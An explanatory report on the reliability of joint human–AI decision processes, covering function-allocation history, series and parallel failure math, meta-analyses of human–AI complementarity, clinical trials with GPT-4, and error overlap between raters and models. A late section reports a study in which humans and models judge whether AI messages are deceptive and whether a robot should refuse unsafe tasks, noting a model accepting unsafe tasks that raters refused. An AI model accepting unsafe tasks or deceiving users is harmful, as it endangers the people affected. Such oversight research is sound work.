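# Designing human–AI decision processes for reliability

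## What a joint human–AI decision process is and what reliability means for it

A joint human–AI decision process is a procedure in which a person and an AI system both contribute to judging a case, and a rule combines their contributions into one decision. Examples include a radiologist reading a scan with the help of an image-analysis program and a reviewer checking code written by a language model. People usually hope that each party will catch some of the other's mistakes. Whether that happens depends on how often each errs, whether they err on the same cases, and which rule combines their contributions.

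Inspecting metal castings in a factory can be a joint human–AI decision process. Each casting is a case, and it may or may not have a crack. An image classifier, a program trained on labelled photographs, labels the casting "cracked" or "sound", and an inspector also looks at it and forms a judgement. The plant then needs a combination rule. It might scrap any casting that either of them calls cracked, scrap only those that both call cracked, or show the inspector the classifier's answer and let the inspector decide. The outcome is that the casting is shipped or scrapped, rightly or wrongly. In this report, the operator is the person in any such process, whatever their trade, and the pair is the operator, the AI system and the combination rule together.

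*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) gives a formal version with the same parts: a case with a true answer, a human prediction, an AI prediction, a protocol for how the person consults the AI, and a final output. Some protocols only select one of the two predictions. Others let the parties exchange information and arrive at an answer that neither began with, as when a doctor and a program start from different diagnoses and the doctor settles on a third. Ferrario and colleagues treat reliability as a property of the process run many times with the task, the protocol and the AI held fixed, so one lucky success is little evidence of reliability. A new version of the classifier, or a new rule about who makes the final decision, creates a new process with no track record yet.

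### From dividing the work to judging the whole

The question of which tasks to give people and which to give machines is older than AI. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, addressed it for air-traffic control with a list that engineers still cite. They judged that people were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large long-term memory, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. They judged machines better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly and precisely, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deducing and computing, and doing many things at once. The psychologists added that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would later build. The classifier on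 the inspection line perceives patterns of light, which the 1951 list counted as a human strength.

A warning in the same chapter bears more directly on joint decisions. Fitts and colleagues argued that people are poor monitors because they grow bored and inattentive in long quiet stretches and sometimes fall asleep, while someone who must take over in an emergency needs to know the situation beforehand. They suggested reversing the usual arrangement so that machines monitor people. Part of this was conjecture. They recommended testing the claim in workplaces such as power plants and military lookout posts, and according to the report's foreword, readers may dispute it.

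Read literally, the Fitts list implies that a designer should automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to the person. In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, de Winter and Dodou (2011) defend it as a rough theory of why automation happens, not as a recipe for design, since engineers do mostly automate where the machine performs better. Critics, including Sidney Dekker, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, argue that people and computers have no fixed strengths and weaknesses to compare, because handing a task to a machine changes what the person does and creates new human weaknesses, often unexpected ones. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the list explains fairly well why a factory buys a classifier but is a poor guide to how the inspector will perform once the classifier is running.

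The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a more ambitious picture in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He took the word "symbiosis" from biology, where it means two dissimilar organisms living in close union. His example was the fig tree, which needs an insect to pollinate it, and that insect, which needs the tree for food. He contrasted symbiosis with tools that merely extend a person's arm or eye, and with half-automated systems in which people do whatever engineers failed to automate. He wanted computers to help people formulate problems as well as solve ones already formulated, and to take part in decisions fast enough to be useful while events are still unfolding.

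In Licklider's division of labour, people would set goals, pose hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate the results. They would also handle very rare situations, because he thought their combined probability was often too large to neglect. Computers would do the clerical work between decisions. When he logged his own working hours in 1957, he found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by searching, calculating and plotting graphs. He gave the computer only a "clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and pattern-matching. The inspection line departs from this plan because its classifier makes the same kind of judgement as the inspector. Licklider also thought the partnership might be temporary. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would do little militarily significant thinking alone before 1980, which left perhaps 15 years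 for symbiosis, though he allowed that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

By the 1980s some programs offered expert advice, and Hollnagel and Woods proposed treating the person and the program as one joint cognitive system, a single unit that pursues goals and adjusts its actions as it goes. In his 1985 article *Cognitive Technologies*, Woods works out what this implies for a typical advisory program of the time. The designers had concentrated on making the program's answers usually correct. They left the user to type in the data and filter out the bad answers, though very little was known about how well people do this filtering. The user was responsible for the result but could only accept or reject what the program proposed. Woods feared that users would drift towards rejecting every answer or never daring to reject one.

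His alternative was to evaluate the person and the machine together as one system, which works well if it does better than either could alone. Linköping University's summary of the field that grew from this work also puts the performance of the whole ahead of the interaction between its parts. Testing the classifier or the inspector alone therefore doesn't show a designer whether the system works well.

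### Better than the operator, or better than both

"Better together" can mean two different things. A pair achieves augmentation when it decides better than the operator alone. It achieves complementarity when it decides better than the operator alone and also better than the AI alone. Some papers call this second result synergy. In the notation of Ferrario and colleagues, where L is a measure of error over a set of cases with known answers, complementarity requires

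L(pair) < min{L(operator), L(AI)}.

A human–AI pair can have augmentation without complementarity. Suppose a radiologist working alone reads 850 of 1,000 scans correctly, an AI system alone reads 930 correctly, and the radiologist assisted by the AI reads 900 correctly. The pair has augmentation because the radiologist reads 50 more scans correctly with the AI than without it, but it lacks complementarity because using the AI's answers unchanged would have given 30 more correct readings. This could happen if the radiologist corrected 25 of the AI's wrong answers but also replaced 55 of its right answers with wrong ones (930 + 25 − 55 = 900).

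If the operator is more accurate than the AI, any pair that beats the operator also beats the AI, so the definitions coincide. They differ only when the AI is more accurate. In that case, a study that only compares assisted operators with unassisted ones can mislead a buyer, because the pair may still be less accurate than the AI alone. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports from earlier reviews that people assisted by AI do better on average than people alone, but that pairs rarely beat both parties.

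Complementarity is still a weaker standard than reliability. It only requires the pair to be right more often than either member alone, so an operator and an AI that are each right 55 per cent of the time achieve it by being right 60 per cent of the time together, even though they still fail on four cases in ten. It can also be established only once the true answers are known. Ferrario and colleagues point out that a decision-maker therefore cannot use it to decide whom to believe on the case at hand.

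### Components in series and in parallel

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system does its job under stated conditions. A process with a reliability of 0.98 therefore has a failure probability of 0.02. The job of a joint decision process is to reach a correct decision, so if a customer receives a cracked casting, the process has failed, whether the classifier or the inspector was at fault. Dietterich's *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence* takes the same view of AI systems in general. It lists errors by human operators and breakdowns in human teams, alongside sensor failures and faulty models, among the things a robust system must withstand.

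Components stand in series when all of them must work for the system to work. The reliability of the system is then the product of the successes:

R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Suppose the camera on the inspection line takes a usable picture of 99 per cent of cracked castings, the classifier detects the crack in 95 per cent of those pictures, and the sorting arm removes 98 per cent of the flagged castings. The line then stops 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 92 per cent, of cracked castings. Nearly 8 per cent of cracked castings get through, even though no single component fails more than 5 per cent of the time.

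Components stand in parallel when any one of them is enough. The system fails only if they all fail, so here the failures multiply:

F = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ

If the inspector misses 10 per cent of cracks, the classifier independently misses 5 per cent, and the plant scraps a part when either raises the alarm, then both miss a crack in 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 of cases, or one in 200. Engineers call this redundancy. More than one component can do the job, so the system can still work if one fails. This is the main reason for expecting a pair to be more reliable than its members. Woods distinguishes redundancy from diversity, as engineers also do for equipment. An operator who works out a complete answer and compares it with the machine's is a redundant component, whereas in a diverse design the two parties approach the problem in different ways. He left open the question of which design is more reliable.

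Both formulas, in the simple form given here, assume independence. For the inspection line, this means that among cracked castings, the inspector is equally likely to miss a crack whether or not the classifier missed it. This is doubtful because hairline cracks are hard for both to detect, and without the assumption the joint miss rate could be anywhere between zero and 5 per cent. When failures tend to fall on the same items, the series formula underestimates reliability and the parallel formula overestimates it. The error matters more in the parallel case because designers use that formula to justify adding a second check.

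The extreme form of the problem is common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly separate safeguards fail together. Suppose the inspector works from the same camera image as the classifier, and a failing lamp leaves 1 per cent of cracked castings too dark to judge. Both miss those cracks, so the joint miss rate cannot fall below 1 per cent, twice the figure the formula gave, however good the inspector and the classifier become. People can also fail together with a machine by believing it. Dietterich cites a Patriot missile system that mistook a returning British fighter jet for an incoming missile. The crew's decision was meant to be a second safeguard, but the crew was new, the equipment was unfamiliar and radio contact with other teams had broken down. They trusted the system and fired, killing two people.

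The inspector's 10 per cent is a human error probability, the estimated chance that a person fails at a defined task under stated conditions. The simplest estimate divides the errors by the opportunities for error, here 10 missed cracks among 100 cracked castings. The probability changes with the conditions, for example when the inspector is at the end of a night shift or has half the time per part. Fitts and colleagues already remarked that people vary notoriously under extreme stress. A figure measured while the inspector worked alone may also stop being valid once the classifier's answer appears on the screen.

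### Counting misses and false alarms apart

Besides missing a crack, the inspector and the classifier can also raise a false alarm by condemning a sound part, and the combination rule affects these two errors in opposite ways. If the plant scraps a part when either objects, the two are in parallel against misses but in series against false alarms, since a sound part must pass both to ship. If the plant scraps a part only when both object, they are in series against misses and in parallel against false alarms.

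In this example, a batch of 10,000 castings contains 100 with cracks. As before, the inspector misses 10 per cent of cracked castings and the classifier misses 5 per cent. The inspector also wrongly rejects 4 per cent of sound castings and the classifier 8 per cent, and their errors are assumed to be independent. The last two columns of the table give the total cost of each arrangement, measured in false alarms, if one miss costs as much as 20 false alarms or as much as 200.

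| Who decides | Missed cracks | False alarms | Accuracy | Cost, miss = 20 | Cost, miss = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector alone | 10 | 396 | 95.9% | 596 | 2,396 |
| Classifier alone | 5 | 792 | 92.0% | 892 | 1,792 |
| Scrap if either objects | 0.5 | 1,156 | 88.4% | 1,166 | 1,256 |
| Scrap only if both object | 14.5 | 32 | 99.5% | 322 | 2,932 |

Accuracy is a poor measure here because cracks are rare. A plant that shipped everything without inspection would be 99 per cent accurate, which is better than three of the four arrangements. The rule that requires two objections is the most accurate of all, so it achieves complementarity by that measure. But it lets through more cracked castings than the inspector would alone.

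The remedy is to count the two kinds of error separately and weight each by what it costs:

total cost = misses × cost of a miss + false alarms × cost of a false alarm

With these figures, the ranking reverses when a miss is about 80 times as harmful as a false alarm. For a garden tool the better rule is probably to require two objections, and for an aircraft part it is almost certainly to act on one. Each party also weighs misses against false alarms in its own judgments. Woods describes an operator who filters machine answers according to two quantities. Sensitivity is the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and the response criterion is how much evidence the operator needs before accepting or rejecting an answer, given the consequences of being wrong. An inspector told to be stricter will miss fewer cracks and reject more sound parts without getting any better at seeing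 cracks.

Whether a pair counts as complementary depends on the costs assigned to errors. If a miss costs as much as 200 false alarms, scrapping an item when either the inspector or the classifier objects costs less than relying on either one alone, while the rule with 99.5 per cent accuracy costs more than relying on either one alone.

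## Deciding whether to pair a human with an AI at all

A designer with a competent operator and a working AI system can leave the decision to the operator, give it to the AI, or pair them. Experiments that measured all three options show that pairing can make decisions worse, even though it often looks like the cautious choice because it seems to add a check without taking anything away.

### What 106 experiments found

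*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments came from 74 papers, selected from 5,126 that were screened. Each paper had to report how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. Many experiments tested several arrangements or used several measures, so they yielded 370 effect sizes.

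Accuracy at sorting images and error in predicting house prices are in different units. To pool them, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in units of the spread of scores:

g ≈ (average score of the pair − average score of the benchmark) / standard deviation of the scores

The full formula also corrects for a bias in small samples. By convention, a g of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

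On average, the human–AI pairs did better than people working alone (g = 0.64, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), which is augmentation. They did not achieve complementarity, because they did worse than whichever of the two, human or AI, did better alone in the same experiment (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the AI would raise people's average score by about 6 points, but the better of the two alone would score about 2 points higher than the pair.

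The pairs beat their weaker member by a wide margin (g = 1.14), so the typical pair's performance fell between that of its two members, closer to the better one. Across all the experiments, the pairs did slightly better than AI alone, though chance could explain the difference (g = 0.30, −0.03 to 0.62), so the results don't show that AI alone usually wins.

The average is a poor forecast for any particular workplace because the results varied so much. The true effects had an estimated variance of 1.19, or a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the average loss. Of the 315 effect sizes for decision tasks scored by accuracy, 175 favoured the better of the human or AI alone and 140 favoured the pair.

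### Which party was better alone

Vaccaro and colleagues found that gains and losses were most clearly associated with two features of the experiments, the kind of task and whether the human or the AI was better at it alone. Decision tasks involve choosing from a fixed set or giving a number, while creation tasks involve open-ended work such as producing a text or an image.

| Experiments | Effect sizes | Pair against the better party (g) | Pair against people alone (g) |
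|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | 0.64 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) | 0.65 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) | 0.52 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | 0.74 |
| People better alone | 121 | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) | 0.40 |

The gap between decision and creation tasks was statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks was estimated from only 34 effect sizes and may be zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect creation tasks suit human–AI pairs because they mix parts that need human insight with routine parts that AI can do. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and then the person made the final choice.

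The last two rows matter more to a designer. When the AI was the stronger party, it helped people most (0.74), but the pair also fell furthest short of the AI alone (−0.54). When people were stronger, the AI helped them less, but the pair usually did better than either alone. A study of how much an AI helps its users could therefore report its best results in cases where the pair is less accurate than the AI alone.

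In a 2023 study included in the meta-analysis, Cabrera, Perer and Hong used the same experimental design for two tasks and found that people with the AI did worse than the AI alone on one and better than either alone on the other. Participants saw a case and the AI's prediction, and some also saw a description of how accurate the AI was on cases of that type. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. When it was to classify photographs of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and people with the AI 90 per cent.

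The AI made 27 errors per 100 cases in both tasks. On the hotel reviews, participants introduced four more errors than they corrected. On the birds, they corrected 17 more than they introduced, so they corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, but the accuracies alone can't confirm this.

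Pairing also doesn't guarantee a gain when the human is better than the AI. In another experiment in the meta-analysis, people edited an AI system's summaries of online posts. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7 for quality, compared with 4.7 for the AI's drafts and 5.8 for summaries people wrote themselves.

Several features that designers often add made no significant difference on average, including explanations of the AI's answer and a display of its confidence. The type of participant also made no significant difference.

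### How far the result carries

Most of these experiments differ from a working control room or clinic. Crowdworkers, who are paid to do small online tasks, were the participants for 164 of the 370 effect sizes, and misjudging a hotel review harms nobody. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that the set-ups researchers study may not represent those used in practice. The results also changed over time, from −0.56 (a loss) in experiments published in 2020 to roughly zero in those from 2022.

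Participants also had little chance to learn when the AI was likely to fail. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that the typical experiment was one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers had been correct. Only ten papers gave such feedback in any condition. Pairs who received it scored slightly above the better of the human or the AI working alone (g = 0.12), and pairs who did not scored slightly below (g = −0.17), although neither figure was clearly different from zero.

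The contrast was sharper when the AI also explained its answers, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. This could be why explanations seemed useless on average, since a user who never learns the true answer can't tell a good explanation from a persuasive bad one. But the 0.30 is based on 24 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero. No experiment assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies may be responsible for the contrast. Feedback is also scarce in some jobs, such as radiology, where a doctor may learn the true diagnosis months later or never.

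Nature Human Behaviour published the reviewers' objections and the replies as *Peer Review Information*. According to that document, the first version of the paper, which the journal sent back in May 2023, covered only 25 studies and also included experiments in which people wrote web pages with the language model GPT-3. One reviewer argued that this version judged human–AI pairs by the wrong measure. People supervise algorithms in bail decisions and radiology, the reviewer wrote, because they worry about rare errors in unusual cases, and an average score doesn't capture the benefit of that supervision.

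Having a person check an AI's answers can reduce dangerous errors even when it lowers overall accuracy. In a hypothetical case, an AI system sorts 10,000 laboratory results and gets 100 wrong, five of them dangerously. An operator who checks its answers corrects four of the dangerous errors and 16 harmless ones, but introduces 40 new harmless errors. Together they make 120 errors, 20 more than the AI alone, but only one is dangerous.

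In reply, Vaccaro and colleagues dropped the GPT-3 experiments, expanded the review to 74 papers, reported the gain over people alone as a second outcome, and recommended measures that weight errors by severity. They accepted the criticism more than they resolved it, because many of the pooled experiments still measured only overall accuracy. The meta-analysis therefore can't show whether the human participants prevented rare, serious errors.

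Beating both the human and the AI is also the wrong test where AI alone isn't an option. If the law requires a person to make the decision, the choice is between the operator alone and the pair, so the relevant test is augmentation, meaning that the pair does better than the operator alone. That test is easy to pass, however. Another reviewer pointed out that Google, Word and Photoshop would all pass it, and objected to the paper's original term, "weak synergy". Vaccaro and colleagues changed the term to "augmentation".

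### Experiments with generative AI

The experiments in the 2024 paper mostly used older systems that sort or predict. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the analysis for generative AI, such as language models and image generators. Its AI agents search for papers, read them and extract the numbers, and the estimates update as new studies appear. The October 2026 version uses 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were included in the 2024 analysis.

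Pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18). Excluding eight outlying experiments shrinks this loss to −0.20. The 2024 paper had named creation tasks with generative AI as promising for complementarity. Some individual studies may have found it there, but the newer tools have not removed the average loss.

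Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came from experiments that also measured the AI alone. The rest can show whether people with AI did better than people alone (augmentation), but not whether they also did better than the AI alone (complementarity). The estimated gain over people alone may also be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The 2024 data showed a similar sign of bias in the comparison with people alone, but not in the comparison with the better of the two alone.

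Some secondary findings differ from those of 2024. Explanations were now associated with larger gains over people alone, and experiments that gave the person and the AI different parts of the task had better results on both comparisons. Crowdworkers gained less than other participants, which is a reason for caution about tools for the general public. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these findings as exploratory because the features overlap across studies and they did not correct for testing many of them. They also checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. When a second AI system from a different company rechecked decisions, it agreed with 90 per cent of those from the first screening and 83 per cent of the later ones on whether to include a paper.

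### Doctors with a language model

Randomised trials with doctors show the same shortfall. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with only the usual reference sources and some with GPT-4 as well. Raters who didn't know who had used the model scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without. The adjusted difference was 2 points, with an interval from −4 to 8, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

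GPT-4 working alone on the same cases had a median score of 92 per cent. Without that result, a hospital might have concluded from the doctors' scores that the model could add little on these cases. It's more likely that the doctors made little use of what the model could do, though the trial didn't test why. GPT-4 didn't save them much time either. Doctors with GPT-4 averaged 519 seconds per case and the others 565, a difference that *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports as not statistically significant.

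The 92 per cent is weaker evidence for using the model alone than it looks. The comparison was secondary, and the interval for the model's lead over unassisted doctors ran from 2 to 30 points. The cases were also written up in advance, whereas in a clinic somebody has to examine the patient and decide which findings to record.

Other trials found larger gains over unassisted doctors. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* compares the Goh trial with one in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five written cases. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2), but each case took about two minutes longer. The task, the scoring or the way the doctors used the model could explain the different result.

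The design of the tool may matter too. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial of a version of GPT customised for collaboration, which showed the clinician's thinking and its own side by side, along with critiques. Clinicians scored 9.9 points higher than with conventional resources when the AI gave the first opinion and 6.8 points higher when it gave the second. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that physicians listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 75 per cent of consultations with an AI assistant and 65 per cent without. But *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a radiology experiment in which neither the model's standard answer nor a list of possible diagnoses clearly improved accuracy compared with no advice (differences of 5.0 and 2.5 points, both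 with intervals that include zero).

These gains show only augmentation, meaning that people did better with AI than without it. The same limit applies to the pooled figures in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, which compare clinicians with and without AI in 23 studies. With AI, clinicians detected 79 per cent of cancers, up from 66 per cent, and correctly cleared 87 per cent of cancer-free cases, up from 82 per cent. In the review's analysis, however, the overall improvement in accuracy was not statistically significant.

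Averages over doctors can also hide opposite effects. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78 per cent of them on a standard measure of telling abnormal scans from normal ones, yet the radiologists did not improve on average when given its output. Some did better with it and others did worse.

### When the average gains but individuals may not

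In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that people and an AI did better together than either did alone, and then asked how many of the people had benefited. In a classroom, 69 participants played an online game in which they managed the stock of one product. In each period, a participant chose how much to order, earned a profit on every unit sold and paid a holding cost on every unit left over. Deliveries could take time to arrive, and some orders never arrived.

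A standard stock-control formula, which calculates an order from past demand, was available in every version of the game. In some versions, a language model received the formula's recommendation, the product description and the dates, and proposed its own order with reasons. Each participant played three products under three different arrangements, combined at random. Baek and colleagues also ran the formula and the model without participants. The scores below are average profits on a common scale.

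| Who decides | Score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Participant, advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| Language model, advised by the formula | 0.482 |
| Language model, with a participant's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Participant, advised by the language model and the formula | 0.534 |

The last arrangement was the best. Compared product by product, it scored 0.050, or about 10 per cent, higher than the better of the participant alone and the model alone. Participants seem to have helped by noticing what the model missed. In one game, for example, they ordered more than it proposed in the later periods, when some earlier orders had not arrived but the formula still counted them as on the way. But when participants could only send the model occasional guidance, the score was slightly below the model's own.

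The "human alone" group already had the formula's advice, so the experiment measures the effect of giving a language model to people who use a conventional algorithm, as many stock managers do. It doesn't measure how unaided people perform.

Human–AI pairs can score higher on average than either humans or the AI alone, even if no person does better than they could have done alone or by copying the AI. Suppose half of a firm's planners would score 40 alone, half would score 60, and the AI scores 50. If the weaker planners copy the AI and the stronger ones ignore it, they score 50 and 60. Their average is 55, compared with 50 for the planners alone and 50 for the AI. The firm gains because only the weaker planners defer to the AI, and it could get the same result by replacing their judgement with the AI's and letting the stronger planners work alone.

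To separate the two kinds of gain, Baek and colleagues define an effect for each person i:

CEᵢ = (score of person i with the AI) − max{score of person i alone, score of the AI alone}

Nobody can directly observe how working with the AI changes one person's score, because someone who has played a game with the AI can't also play it afresh without it. But comparing the two groups' scores gives a minimum for the share of people who benefit. For example, if 70 per cent of people would score 50 or less using the better of their own judgement and the AI's, but only 30 per cent score 50 or less when they work with the AI, then working with it must have raised at least 40 per cent of people above 50. The highest minimum comes from the score at which the gap between the two percentages is widest.

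For the three products, the minimum was 60, 30 and 36 per cent of participants, so some people probably did achieve more with the model than either could alone. But the evidence is firm for only one product, the only one for which the average individual effect was clearly above zero. For another, the average was slightly negative. Each combination of product and arrangement also had only about 20 participants, and in groups that small, the widest gap will usually be above zero by chance alone.

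### Choosing between the operator, the AI and the pair

In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro says organisations tend to overestimate the systems they already have. The article recommends randomised experiments that compare all three options.

1. Establish which options are permitted. If a person must make the decision, AI alone drops out as a choice, but its score is still worth having because it shows how much the pair is losing.
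2. Collect past cases with known answers that resemble the future work and that the AI has not seen in training. Include enough of the rare, costly cases to judge performance on them, and give them their true frequency again when computing totals.
3. Run the AI alone on every case. This takes little staff time, and a comparison with the operators' past record gives an early sign of which party is stronger.
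4. Assign operators at random to judge cases alone or with the AI. Use the people, screens, time limits and combination rule that the real process will have. Let them practise first, and give them feedback only if the job will provide it.
5. Count misses, false alarms and time for each option, weight them by cost, and compare the pair with each party separately. Look at individual operators as well as the average.

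Small trials can easily miss a useful difference. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 90 to 93 per cent, a trial needs roughly 1,350 independent cases in each group, and more if a few operators judge them all.

| Result of the test | Choice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The pair costs less than either alone | The pair | Birds: people 81%, AI 73%, pair 90% |
| AI alone costs least | AI alone, if permitted | Hotel reviews: people 55%, AI 73%, pair 69% |
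| The operator alone costs least | The operator alone | Summaries, out of 7: people 5.8, AI 4.7, pair 5.5 |

The examples use accuracy or quality as a stand-in for the consequences of errors, and weighting errors by their seriousness could change the choice. If AI alone is best but not permitted, the pair is still the right choice when it beats the operator alone. If the pair performs about as well as the better party alone, the better party alone is usually preferable because it takes one judgement instead of two. The exception is a pair that catches rare, serious errors. A test of ordinary size may include too few of these errors to show whether the pair catches them.

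A designer can use the published averages to decide how sceptical to be before testing a pair. When operators are stronger than the AI, pairs have usually beaten both, so it is reasonable to test the pair. When the AI is stronger, pairs have usually done worse than the AI alone, so a designer who wants to keep a person in the decision should be able to name the errors that person will catch, and then check that the person catches them. A poor result rules out only the arrangement that was tested. In the inventory game, the same group of people working with the same model did worse than the model alone under one arrangement and better than it under another.

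## Measuring where human and AI errors overlap

How much pairing an operator with an AI could gain depends not only on how often each errs but also on whether they err on the same cases. Suppose each is wrong on 20 cases in 100. If they are wrong on the same 20, a rule that chooses between their answers can get at most 80 right. If they are never wrong on the same case, a perfect rule would get all 100 right. Error overlap is the share of cases that both get wrong, compared with the share expected if their errors were independent.

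### Filling in the error table

1. Collect cases with known answers, in the mix of easy and hard that the real work will bring.
2. Have the operator and the AI judge every case separately, so that neither sees the other's answer.
3. Mark each answer right or wrong.
4. Count the cases in four groups: both right, only the operator right, only the AI right, and both wrong.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap for the checking of AI outputs in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They assembled 3,957 items from eight data sets. For some items, raters judged whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task. For others, they answered factual questions. The 416 raters, recruited online, gave 35,613 judgements. Each item received three judgements without help and three under each of two kinds of AI assistance,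 and the most common answer in each set of three counted as the human answer. The table below compares unassisted raters with the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the shares for "both right" and "both wrong" derived from the published figures by subtraction.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| Human wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

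Only the human was right on 12.7 per cent of the items, only the AI was right on 15.5 per cent, and neither was right on 22.0 per cent. The AI was the more accurate of the two, at 65.3 per cent. Someone who always knew whose answer to take would be right on 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0 per cent. In general, choosing between two answers can improve on the more accurate party by at most the share of items that only the other party gets right. Even if the human and the AI often disagree, the human can therefore add almost nothing when the AI is right in nearly every disagreement.

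The 78.0 per cent ceiling applies only to processes that choose either the operator's answer or the AI's. Ferrario and colleagues acknowledge that an operator and an AI that exchange information can reach a right answer that neither began with. The exchange can also lead them to abandon a right answer.

When misses and false alarms are not equally harmful, designers should tabulate them separately. On household-robot tasks that spelled out the objects and actions, Shi and colleagues found that raters correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that the raters accepted. On safe tasks, Sonnet was right in 15 of the 16 disagreements. Combining these counts would show that the raters were right in most disagreements, but hide that Sonnet was right in nearly all of those on safe tasks. If an unsafe action is much worse than a needless refusal,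 the separate counts suggest letting a human refusal stand.

The comparison is also easy to get wrong. Shi and colleagues report finding and correcting two faults in their own data. On one set of factual questions, leftover responses from an earlier collection gave the unassisted group about seven votes per question, while the assisted groups had about three. Larger groups vote more accurately, so the unassisted raters looked better than they were. On another set of questions, the scoring software discarded 26 per cent of the unassisted raters' answers because of how they were typed, but almost none of the answers entered through one of the assisted screens.

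Even after these corrections, the "human" answers in the table come from a vote of three people. On the test items about cultural knowledge, the vote was right 71 per cent of the time, while single raters were right 60 per cent of the time. A workplace that will have one operator per case should fill in the table with individual operators' answers.

### Putting a number on the overlap

Let h be the operator's error rate, a the AI's error rate, and b the share of cases that both get wrong. If the errors were independent, b would equal h × a. The correlation of errors, written φ (phi), measures how far b departs from that:

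φ = (b − h × a) / √(h(1 − h) × a(1 − a))

A φ of zero means the errors are independent, and a positive φ means they coincide more often than chance. A negative φ means each party tends to be right where the other is wrong. φ reaches its maximum of 1 when the two fail on exactly the same cases. Two parties with different error rates can't reach 1, because the one that errs more must sometimes err alone.

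For the table above, h × a is 0.375 × 0.347 = 0.130, so if the errors had been independent, both parties would have been wrong on 13.0 per cent of items. They were both wrong on 22.0 per cent. Dividing the difference, 0.090, by 0.230 gives a φ of about 0.39. The overlap also lowers the ceiling from 87.0 per cent to 78.0 per cent.

Shi and colleagues report a φ of 0.41 on the 3,163 items set aside for testing. On the same items, φ between Sonnet and a second language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, was 0.60. The human votes were slightly less accurate than either model, but choosing perfectly between a model and the humans would have given the right answer on 78 to 79 per cent of items, compared with 75 per cent for choosing perfectly between the two models. A plant that wants a second check on its classifier could therefore do worse by choosing the more accurate candidate, if that candidate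 is another classifier that makes similar errors.

The values behind this average differ widely between tasks. The accuracies that Shi and colleagues report for each data set imply the following values for Sonnet and unassisted raters on the test items.

| Task | Items | Human right | AI right | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should a household robot do this? | 511 | 84.7% | 78.3% | 11.7% | 3.3% | 0.56 |
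| Which statements about a culture are true? | 1,227 | 71.0% | 72.8% | 16.3% | 7.9% | 0.42 |
| Is this AI message deceptive? | 371 | 46.9% | 46.6% | 38.5% | 28.4% | 0.41 |
| Which of two replies did a user prefer? | 412 | 46.1% | 53.4% | 29.6% | 25.1% | 0.18 |
| When should groups be treated differently? | 58 | 37.9% | 84.5% | 8.6% | 9.6% | −0.06 |

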